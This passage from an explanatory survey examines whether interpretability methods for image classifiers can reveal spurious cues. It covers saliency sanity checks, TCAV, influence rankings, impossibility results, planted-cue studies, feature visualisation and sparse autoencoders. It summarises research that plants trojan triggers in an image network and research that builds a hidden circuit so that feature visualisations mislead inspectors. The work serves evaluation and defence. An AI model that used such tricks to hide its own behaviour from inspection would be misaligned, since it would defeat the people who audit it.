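If any of these methods highlights the snow behind a wolf, the classifier may be responding to the snow's colour, its brightness, its lack of fine detail, or its slight out-of-focus blur. Two classifiers could have identical maps for every winter photograph and still fail in different conditions. One that uses whiteness may call a husky on pale sand a wolf, while one that uses smoothness may make the same mistake in fog.

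A map that highlights the animal is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show which of the animal's features the classifier used. The pixels of a snowshoe hare show both its outline, which stays the same all year, and its coat colour, which changes with the season. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, which predict labels but are invisible to people, can also lie on the animal. Some seasonal cues, such as the bluish tint of winter light, affect every pixel a little, so a map can't show them as a distinct region.

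*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same distinction between which inputs matter and how a model uses them. It recommends attribution methods for triage, debugging and a first audit, but says they are not enough on their own to explain a model's internal computation. It also notes that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

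Even the location that an attribution map highlights may be less informative than it seems. *Feature salience* (2026) found that these maps tend to highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative for the task. Brain lesions stand out from the surrounding tissue in scans, so a map may highlight a lesion only because it is easy to see. A dark moose on white snow stands out at least as much, so a map that traces the moose is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the snow.

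### The sanity checks of 2018

Researchers had long judged saliency maps partly by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on appearance in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot explain what the network learned.

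Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network and produces crisp, attractive pictures, failed. Its map of a bird stayed almost the same when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

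Integrated gradients fell in between. The bird's outline remained visible after many layers had become random, but the signs of the attributions, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, changed completely.

The results were widely cited as a reason to reject certain methods, but they were soon criticized. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to an early version of the work, which used handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such a picture are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them zero for any network, so the maps of any two networks agree on most pixels. Taking absolute values had also removed the signs. With the signs kept, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly added that this did not make the maps trustworthy.

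The choice of task also affected the results. A photograph with one centred object has only one sensible place to highlight, and a network with random weights may highlight it as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore put two objects in each picture, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group, here the espresso. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both objects in a random one, so guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on this task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights.

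Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The weight test gives high scores to maps that change, so a map made of random dots gets an excellent score. The test can also give a faithful map a low score. When only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still detect the same things. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues then blurred parts of each picture and checked whether the change in the model's output matched the map. By this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from 2018.

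*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) repaired the weight test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, so noisy methods no longer have an advantage. The other makes every layer random and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. None of the ten methods compared was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as a faithful map of a random network should be.

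The weight test is still in use, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). All sides accept its premise that an explanation has to depend on the model, but meeting that requirement isn't enough, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still leave out the snow.

### Concept activation vectors

Concept methods avoid some of the ambiguity of maps because the user names the property in advance. The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To test whether a wolf classifier uses snow, the user collects pictures of snow and random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the layer's activations for the snow pictures from those for the random pictures. The concept activation vector v is the direction that points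 from the random pictures' activations towards those of the snow pictures.

For each wolf photograph, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the "wolf" score. If h is the activity at the chosen layer, this is the sign of

∇_h S · v.

The TCAV score is the share of wolf photographs for which the result is positive. The user repeats the procedure with other random pictures to check that the score is not due to chance. The final result might be a score of 0.9 for snow in the wolf class.

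A score of 0.9 means that the step helps in nine photographs out of ten, but it doesn't measure how much the step helps. In both of the wolf examples with two cues, more snow always raises the "wolf" score, so an ideal TCAV test would give both classifiers a score of 1, even though one falls to 50% in summer and the other stays at 98%.

The example pictures also make the meaning of v ambiguous, because photographs of snow tend to contain low light, bare branches and few colours, and v may point partly towards any of these. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that classifiers trained on a network's internal activity need carefully chosen data and detect correlations rather than causes.

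TCAV's main limit is that it tests only the concepts someone thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise certain fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A biologist listing concepts for such a fish would probably include fins, scales and water, get reasonable scores for all three, and never test fingers. Similarly, someone might think to test snow but not a slight frost on the lens. Methods that look for a network's features without such a list, including feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders, have other difficulties.

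### Ranking training images by influence

Another approach traces a prediction back to the pictures the model learned from. Ideally, engineers would remove one training picture, train the network again and see how the prediction changes, but doing this for every picture would take far too long. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed in 2017 how to estimate the result with influence functions, an older tool from statistics. Removing picture z from a training set of n pictures changes the error on a test picture by about

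(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the error on a picture, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H describes how the gradient of the average training error changes as the weights change. The product is large and positive if the gradients for the two pictures point in similar directions. For a network with 25 million weights, H has 625 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a well-defined minimum, which is rarely true of deep networks.

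The user sees a list of training photographs, with the most helpful at the top. If a wolf in a summer meadow was labelled "husky", the list might consist of huskies on grass. This is a useful hint that the grass caused the error, but those photographs may also share a camera angle, a pose and a time of day with the test picture, and the ranking does not show which of these mattered. The ranking can also understate a common cue. When 950 of 1,000 training pictures fit the snow rule, removing any one of them leaves 949 that fit it, so each has little influence even though together they caused the error.

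### Two models with the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of explanation methods has limitations that a better method within the family could not fix.

For example, two models might each take one input x, the brightness of the snow, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. The first model's score is f(x) = x. The second model's score is g(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls in a straight line to 1 at x = 1.

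| Snow brightness x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 (the photograph) | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 1. For f the slope is always 1, so the attribution is 1. For g the slope is 2 over the first three quarters of the path and −2 over the last quarter, so the attribution is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. Making the snow slightly duller, from 1 to 0.9, lowers f by 0.1 but raises g by 0.2, and because the two attributions are equal, someone who has only the attribution cannot tell which will happen.

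More computing power would not help, because when a model has only one input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score at the photograph minus the score at the baseline. That difference contains no information about the model's scores for inputs between those two points or near them.

The general theorem treats reading an attribution as a yes-or-no test, for example of whether slightly more snow would raise the score. Such a test has two success rates, one for models where the right answer is yes and one for models where it is no. Flipping a coin gives 50% for each, and always answering "yes" gives 100% and 0%, so the two rates add up to 100% either way. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total, under these conditions:

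- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, which means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, so that it includes models that bend near the photograph, as g does. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The feature can take values beyond both the baseline and the photograph.

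Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The snow example illustrates the theorem but doesn't strictly meet the last condition, because brightness here can only range from 0 to 1.

The result concerns what integrated gradients can guarantee, so it does not prove that the method misleads on any given wolf classifier. A trained network might happen to be smooth enough for the attribution to be a good guide, but the attribution cannot show whether it is. In tests on image models, however, the success rates were close to those of random guessing.

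Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. At the photograph they are 1 for f and −2 for g, and these values correctly predict the effect of slightly duller snow. But extrapolating from g's gradient would lead us to expect a higher score when all the snow melts, and the score actually drops from 1 to 0.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to features that occur together, such as snow and bare branches. Two classifiers can be equally accurate even if one relies more on snow and the other more on branches. A ranking of these features that is faithful to each classifier must therefore differ between them. An explanation can stay the same and be faithful to both only if it leaves the features unranked. An engineer who retrains a wildlife classifier on the same photographs may therefore get a different explanation with no change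 in accuracy.

### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that we can still learn about a model. They recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on altered inputs. To find out whether slightly duller snow lowers the score, we only need to run both models with the snow's brightness at 0.9. The scores are 0.9 and 1.2, which answers the question for that change.

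Testing many separate pixels this way can take a lot of computation, because each altered picture needs its own run of the model. But people who use wildlife cameras seldom care about single pixels. They want to know whether the label stays the same without the snow, so they can replace the whole background at once. Testing 500 winter photographs with and without their snow takes 1,000 runs, which a modern graphics card can finish within minutes.

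Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training set. The test therefore needs the control described earlier, which pastes the animal onto another snowy background.

A direct test also shares TCAV's main limit, because someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on the snow before they can test this by removing it. Maps don't require anyone to suspect a cue in advance. This is the best argument for continuing to use them, but it holds only if they do draw attention to cues nobody was looking for. Experimenters can check this by planting a cue.

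## Experiments that plant a known cue and test whether explanations reveal it

Nobody knows for certain which features an ordinary classifier relies on, so nobody can be sure an explanation of it is right. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a spurious feature in some of the training pictures, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and then checking whether an explanation leads people to it.

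### A wolf classifier built to fail

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on them. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

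The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, and the classifier had misclassified a picture of a husky on snow and one of a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

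Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

That is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. The ten pictures included both kinds of mistake that reveal the classifier's reliance on snow, and nearly half the students had thought of snow without any help. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same pictures twice. A later user study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) included a group that received uninformative explanations, to check whether explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. Those participants became worse at predicting the classifier's answers, so extra attention probably doesn't fully explain why explanations help.

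### Tags, stripes and blur

Someone checking a real classifier may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed the experiments in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* for that situation. They used three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted a cue in one class only. The cue was a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

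To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score, the percentage of pictures that the model switched to the marked class when the cue was added. They used only pictures that lacked the cue and that the model had not already assigned to that class. They called a model faulty if it scored above 85%. A normal model had to score below 10% for every class and all three cues.

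They then compared attribution maps using a standard measure of how similar two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a faulty model highlights only the planted cue. The table gives the range of average results for the tag across the three tasks.

| Maps compared | Gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
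|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged pictures, and the ideal map | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Faulty and normal models on clean pictures | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Faulty and normal models on tagged pictures | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Normal model on tagged pictures, and the ideal map | 0.41 to 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.81 |

The top row covers the easy case, in which the user knows about the tag and has pictures that contain it. The maps highlighted the tag, and guided backpropagation, which had failed the sanity checks of 2018, did best. The results for stripes were similar. For blur, the values in the top row fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps did not reveal this cue even when the user knew what to look for. Blur removes detail, which leaves little for a map to highlight.

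The bottom row shows how often a map would give a false alarm by highlighting the tag when the model doesn't use it. Maps of normal models did highlight the tag. For dog breeds, a normal model's plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal "tag only" map (0.76) than a faulty model's was (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

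Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV and influence functions. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them by name, but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When the user tested only medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of faulty models from those of normal ones. An automatic version of TCAV, which cuts pictures into segments and treats each as a possible concept, isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

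Influence functions placed more training pictures with the cue near the top of their rankings when the model was faulty, but only if the test picture also contained the cue. However, faulty models also scored better than normal ones on a common quality check for such rankings, which counts how many of the top pictures share the test picture's class. If snow appears only with wolves, a ranking that groups pictures by snow also groups wolves together, so it scores well on this check.

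### Did the maps miss the unknown cue?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps do not reveal a visible cue that the user doesn't know about. They base this on the comparison using clean pictures, which represents a user who has no pictures containing the cue. If a faulty model's maps closely resemble a normal model's on these pictures, the faulty model would look normal to that user.

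The numbers support this conclusion only for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or nearly weak on the researchers' scale. With blur as the planted cue, it was lower, at 0.22 to 0.38. The maps of faulty models therefore looked different from those of normal models, even on pictures without the cue.

This difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ, because retraining alone can change a map. The published comparisons are all between faulty and normal models. If two normal models also had a similarity of about 0.4, the tag would not explain the difference.

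The difference is also of little use to someone who has only one model. In another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, people saw explanations of two text classifiers side by side, and most picked the one that worked better on new websites, although it had scored lower in the usual test. An ecologist with a single wolf classifier, however, has no normal version to compare it with. Even if she had one, she would learn from a difference between the maps that something was wrong, but not that the cause was the snow.

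### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same paper includes a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the others. The table gives the median ratings.

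| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively. With a warning, only TCAV did.

Among people who received no warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV still gave normal models a 4, so they seem to have partly distinguished the two kinds. Those with influence rankings gave both kinds a 3, which suggests that they doubted the models in general and did not detect the faulty ones.

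However, a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital is unlikely to withdraw a model because its reviewers were undecided. A one-point difference also may not be due to the explanations, since people who received a warning but no explanation gave normal models a median rating of 3 and faulty ones a median of 4.

### Information in the maps that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence of spurious features than people notice. They also criticised how Adebayo's group measured similarity. When they computed the known-cue measure for invented maps on simple shape drawings, perfect maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

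Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier:

1. For each planted cue, train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not, all from different starting weights.
2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell which kind of model each explanation came from.
3. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Guessing would be right half the time.

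The planted cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The second classifier identified the kind of model from a single integrated-gradients map at least 98% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and 72% to 83% of the time on another. Across the two collections, it was right 68% to 89% of the time when given rankings of training pictures and 57% to 74% of the time when given concept explanations.

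Most surprisingly, on the collection where maps worked best, the second classifier was still right at least 98% of the time when the pictures had no planted cue and came from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could find no obvious sign in the maps of these pictures that a person could use. On the other collection, the classifier's accuracy on such pictures was only 59% to 69%.

These results provide the baseline missing from the earlier study. The second classifier was tested on explanations from models that were not used in its training, so ordinary variation between training runs cannot explain its success. Training on a spurious cue leaves detectable traces in the maps, at least for simple shapes.

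But the cue was not entirely unknown, because the second classifier had learned from 140 models that the researchers had sorted by whether they relied on it. To use this method on a wolf classifier, an ecologist would need to train dozens of models that rely on snow and dozens that don't, which she would do only if she already suspected snow. The experiment did not show that a classifier trained to detect reliance on stripes would also detect reliance on another cue.

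### Maps that highlight the cue whether or not the model uses it

The false alarms in the X-ray and dog experiments fit the earlier point that maps tend to highlight whatever stands out. The evidence for that point comes from *Feature salience*, in which Benedict Clark and three co-authors trained networks on photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. For one set of networks, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, which made it a useful cue. For another, half of each species had it, so it didn't help tell them apart. The rest were trained without watermarks.

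The networks in the first set relied on the watermark. The chance that they gave a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark became equally common in images of both species.

All five attribution methods nevertheless gave pixels under the watermark roughly twice the average importance for all three sets of networks. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the network had learned the watermark as a useful or useless cue explained only 2% to 3%. The maps therefore partly reflected what the network had learned, as in the experiments with simple shapes, but the much larger effect of the picture itself obscured this.

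A second experiment is closer to seasonal change. Clark's group took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on them scored 97% on similar pictures but only 64% when lightness no longer depended on the class. Four of the five explanation methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, and they did much the same for networks that had not learned to use lightness. Such maps could easily fail to reveal that a wildlife classifier relied on low winter light.

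These experiments used one standard type of convolutional network and the default settings of each method, so other combinations might do better.

### Twelve planted trojans

Attribution maps need a picture that contains the cue, but an unknown cue may be missing from the pictures an engineer has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared maps with methods that need no such picture. They planted 12 trojans, which are triggers that make a network give a particular wrong label, in a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes:

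- Four were small stickers. A smiley face, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were styles that changed the look of the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture.
- Four were ordinary objects already in the photograph. A fork, for example, led to the answer "cicada".

The researchers altered or relabelled only about one picture in 3,000 for each sticker or style, and one in 1,500 for each object. The stickers and styles then worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would have shown little sign of the planted cues.

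The researchers gave the maps an easy test by using pictures that contained the stickers. They tested 16 attribution methods on two networks and measured how well each map matched the sticker's true position. Their baseline was an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline, though five other methods, including LIME, did somewhat better than it on average.

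Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the classifier's score changes, so it is close to the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones, and several features acting together. The last two weaknesses are relevant to snow, which often covers much of the picture and appears with other winter cues.

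Feature synthesis starts from a chosen label. A program adjusts an artificial picture until the network gives it that label with high confidence, and a person then looks at the result for clues. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own. In surveys of 1,000 people, participants chose which of eight possible triggers the synthetic pictures resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

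With the best single method, people identified the right trigger 47% of the time, and showing them the results of all nine methods together raised this only to 49%. The best method helped them identify about 80% of the object triggers and half of the stickers, but only 12% of the styles, which is no better than guessing. Snow, fog and low sun are more like styles than stickers because they change how the whole scene looks.

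People also had more help than they would have in practice. The program generated synthetic pictures for the label that the researchers had tied to the trigger, and the right answer was among the eight options. An engineer who didn't suspect a trigger would have to examine pictures for every label and think of the explanation herself.

Even so, feature synthesis can find flaws that nobody planted. One of the group's new methods searches more than 265,000 natural image patches for ones that affect a network much as the synthetic pictures do. It found that pasting a cat onto a photograph of a photocopier could make the network label the photocopier a printer, though this does not show that the network learned to associate cats with printers from its training data.

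### When a map falls on the background

Many people judge a classifier by how much of its importance map falls on the object. If most of the importance is on the moose, they consider the classifier sound, and if much of it is on the snow, they suspect a spurious feature. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this habit with computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. Some sets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, while others used random surroundings. The researchers trained three kinds of network on each set and measured the share of positive importance that fell on the sign.

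Networks trained on realistic surroundings usually put less importance on the sign, as people commonly assume. But with SHAP, the difference was at most 2.6 percentage points, and the choice of network and task mattered more. ResNet-50, an older network, put 73% to 74% of the importance on the sign, while two newer ones put 62% to 66% there. When networks had to distinguish only triangular signs from each other, the share on those signs rose by 6 to 8 points. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network needs the area around a sign to recognise its outline, and that outlines don't help when every sign has the same one.

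Even when the networks were trained on random surroundings, which contained no information about which sign it was, 26% to 36% of the importance fell outside the sign. A map with 30% of its importance on the snow around a moose might likewise reflect the moose's outline. Networks trained on realistic surroundings were slightly but consistently more accurate on realistic test pictures, so their use of the background was not a fault as long as signs stayed in their usual places.

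The study provides little evidence about strong cues. The surroundings only separated town from countryside, leaving dozens of possible signs, and every network was more than 99% accurate.

A map can also highlight the object when the background influences the prediction. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives the example of a sofa in a lakeside setting. If a missing background caused the error, a map of the picture may have nothing to highlight. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in the training pictures of a sheep classifier, then examined a mislabelled test picture without the patch. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch because it was not in the picture. For the same reason, a map of a wolf mislabelled as a husky in July cannot highlight the snow whose absence caused the error.

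The paper's own method instead looks for the cue in the training pictures, scoring their pixels by how much they influenced the prediction. As the researchers planted the patch in more pictures and the model relied on it more, the method gave the patch more importance. The method combines the strengths of maps and influence rankings, and it suits seasonal errors well because the snow is still in the winter training set.

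### From planted cues to natural ones

A planted cue is usually stronger and tidier than a natural one. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the approach to explanations of large pretrained models, the cue matches the label in 98% of the training pictures for two of the tasks. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real flaws. If so, a method that misses a planted cue is unlikely to do better on a faint natural one, which may escape even methods that find the planted cue.

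The spurious score used by Adebayo's group also selects extreme cases. The wolf classifier that always follows the snow would score 100%, because adding snow turns every "husky" into a "wolf". The one that gives the animal more weight than the snow would score zero and count as normal, because snow alone never changes its answer. But it also mislabels wolves on bare ground once a thinner summer coat weakens the evidence from the animal. Models that rely partly on a background are probably common in practice, and an experiment that compares only the two extremes leaves them out.

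Planted cues also have clear boundaries. Experimenters can add or remove a tag without changing anything else in the picture, and they know exactly which pixels a correct map should highlight. Snow's boundary is less clear because snow covers an animal's feet, reflects light onto its belly and usually comes with bare branches. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct map for real photographs fundamentally ill-defined, so it tests maps on geometric shapes in front of busy backgrounds. Every shape appears with the same mix of backgrounds, so any importance a map assigns to the background must be a mistake.

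Some recent experiments plant cues that more closely resemble weather. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the task is to classify a small square as dark or bright, and the planted cue is the brightness of the entire background. This models snow better than a hospital tag does, but the background is still a single uniform property that experimenters can set to any value.

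Snow should in one respect be easier to detect than a planted cue. Many people already suspect it, as 12 of the 27 students did before they saw any explanation, and a winter collection contains plenty of pictures of it. Frost on a lens or a slight change in colour is less likely to occur to anyone, including the people who design these experiments. They can plant only cues they have thought of, so their results do not cover features that nobody has a name for. The experiments also cannot show how often classifiers learn spurious features from ordinary photographs, because the experimenters chose in advance which one the classifier would learn.

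## Studies of whether a network's internal features can be understood

Planted cues and TCAV both depend on someone thinking of the cue first. Examining a network's own units, also called neurons, would avoid this. If every unit stood for one property that people have a word for, an ecologist could go through the units that raise the score for "wolf" and find snow or lens frost without having suspected either. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares interpreting a network's units to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs.

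### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation works like the feature synthesis in the trojan experiments, but it usually targets a single unit instead of a label. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's output. It is looking for the picture x that maximises

a(x) − R(x),

where a(x) is the unit's output and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without the penalty, the result often looks like static.

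Olah treats the resulting picture as a variable name, which suggests what a unit does but doesn't prove it. The weights between units give stronger evidence. In InceptionV1, a unit for a dog's head excites a unit for a head with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. A car unit responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Researchers call such a group of connected units a circuit. They understood the circuit for curve detectors well enough to rewrite it from scratch.

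Curve detectors are unusually well understood, and other units may be harder to understand. Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested 767 units from nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw some pictures that strongly activate a unit and some that barely do, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 answers, no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old. Participants did better when the example pictures were real photographs than when they were visualisations.

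In the same year, Robert Geirhos and four co-authors showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* that a visualisation can be completely wrong. The optimisation passes through pictures that look nothing like photographs, so the researchers added a small circuit that recognises such pictures and switches the unit to a different response. The visualisation then showed whatever pattern they had chosen, while the unit still behaved normally on photographs. They also found that ordinary networks, without this circuit, process visualisations very differently from photographs.

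Feature visualisation has revealed at least one spurious feature that nobody seems to have been looking for. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka used a network to generate pictures for the label "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The network had probably seen few dumbbells without someone lifting them. But an arm has a clear shape, unlike the scene-wide changes that people failed to identify in the surveys by Casper and colleagues.

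### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. If a unit that raises the "wolf" score responds to both snow and white lettering, its activity alone doesn't show which one the classifier has detected.

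The leading explanation has been superposition. A network may need more features than it has units, so it represents each feature as a direction, a particular combination of activity across several units. Olah describes small artificial networks that fit five features into two dimensions.

Suppose the five features are snow, wheels, beaks, lettering and flames, and their directions point, in that order, to the corners of a regular pentagon. The network detects a feature by measuring how far the current activity points in that feature's direction. If only snow is present, the reading is 1 for snow, 0.31 for wheels and flames, and −0.81 for beaks and lettering. A threshold of 0.5 therefore correctly identifies snow as the only feature present.

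If snow and beaks are both present, their effects partly cancel. Each reads only 0.19, while wheels, whose direction lies between theirs, read 0.62. The network misses the snow and the beaks and detects wheels that aren't there. Superposition is therefore only worthwhile if the features rarely occur together.

In this example, both units respond to several of the five features, so inspecting each unit separately would not produce a clean list of them. Someone would first have to find the five feature directions.

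### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to find these directions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied one to CLIP as follows:

1. A program runs many photographs through the finished vision model and records the activity at one layer. For each patch of a photograph, this gives a list x of 768 numbers.
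2. The encoder turns x into a much longer list of 24,576 numbers, one for each candidate feature: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the original list: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_k.
5. People look at the patches that activate a feature most and give it a name.

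The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second part penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given patch. The method does not require anyone to supply a list of concepts.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature with true strength c and recorded strength f, the loss is (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = c − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the SAE records a feature of strength 1 as 0.8, and any feature of strength 0.2 or less as zero. It could therefore miss a faint blue tint from winter light that the classifier still uses. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the few strongest features, so they can also miss faint ones.

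### Editing one feature

Stevens and colleagues argue that a name for a feature is only a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and sees what happens. Their edit keeps the part of the activity that the SAE failed to rebuild, so changing feature k from f_k to f_k′ gives

x′ = x + (f_k′ − f_k) d_k,

where d_k is the feature's direction. Nothing else changes at that layer, and the later layers then run as usual.

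Reducing a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another test, a model labelled each part of a beach scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels on the sandy parts to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged.

An ecologist could suppress "snow" in the same way and see whether the network still labels the wolves as wolves, without pasting them onto new backgrounds. The edited activity may still be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so suppressing an unrelated feature would be a useful control. The researchers also found the published examples by hand, so these don't show how often such edits fail.

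Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe a feature that was active on pale tail feathers but might have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. They strengthened the feature and used another network to turn the edited activity back into a picture. The tail became whiter, which suggested that the feature represented colour, although even a successful edit may not show what a feature means.

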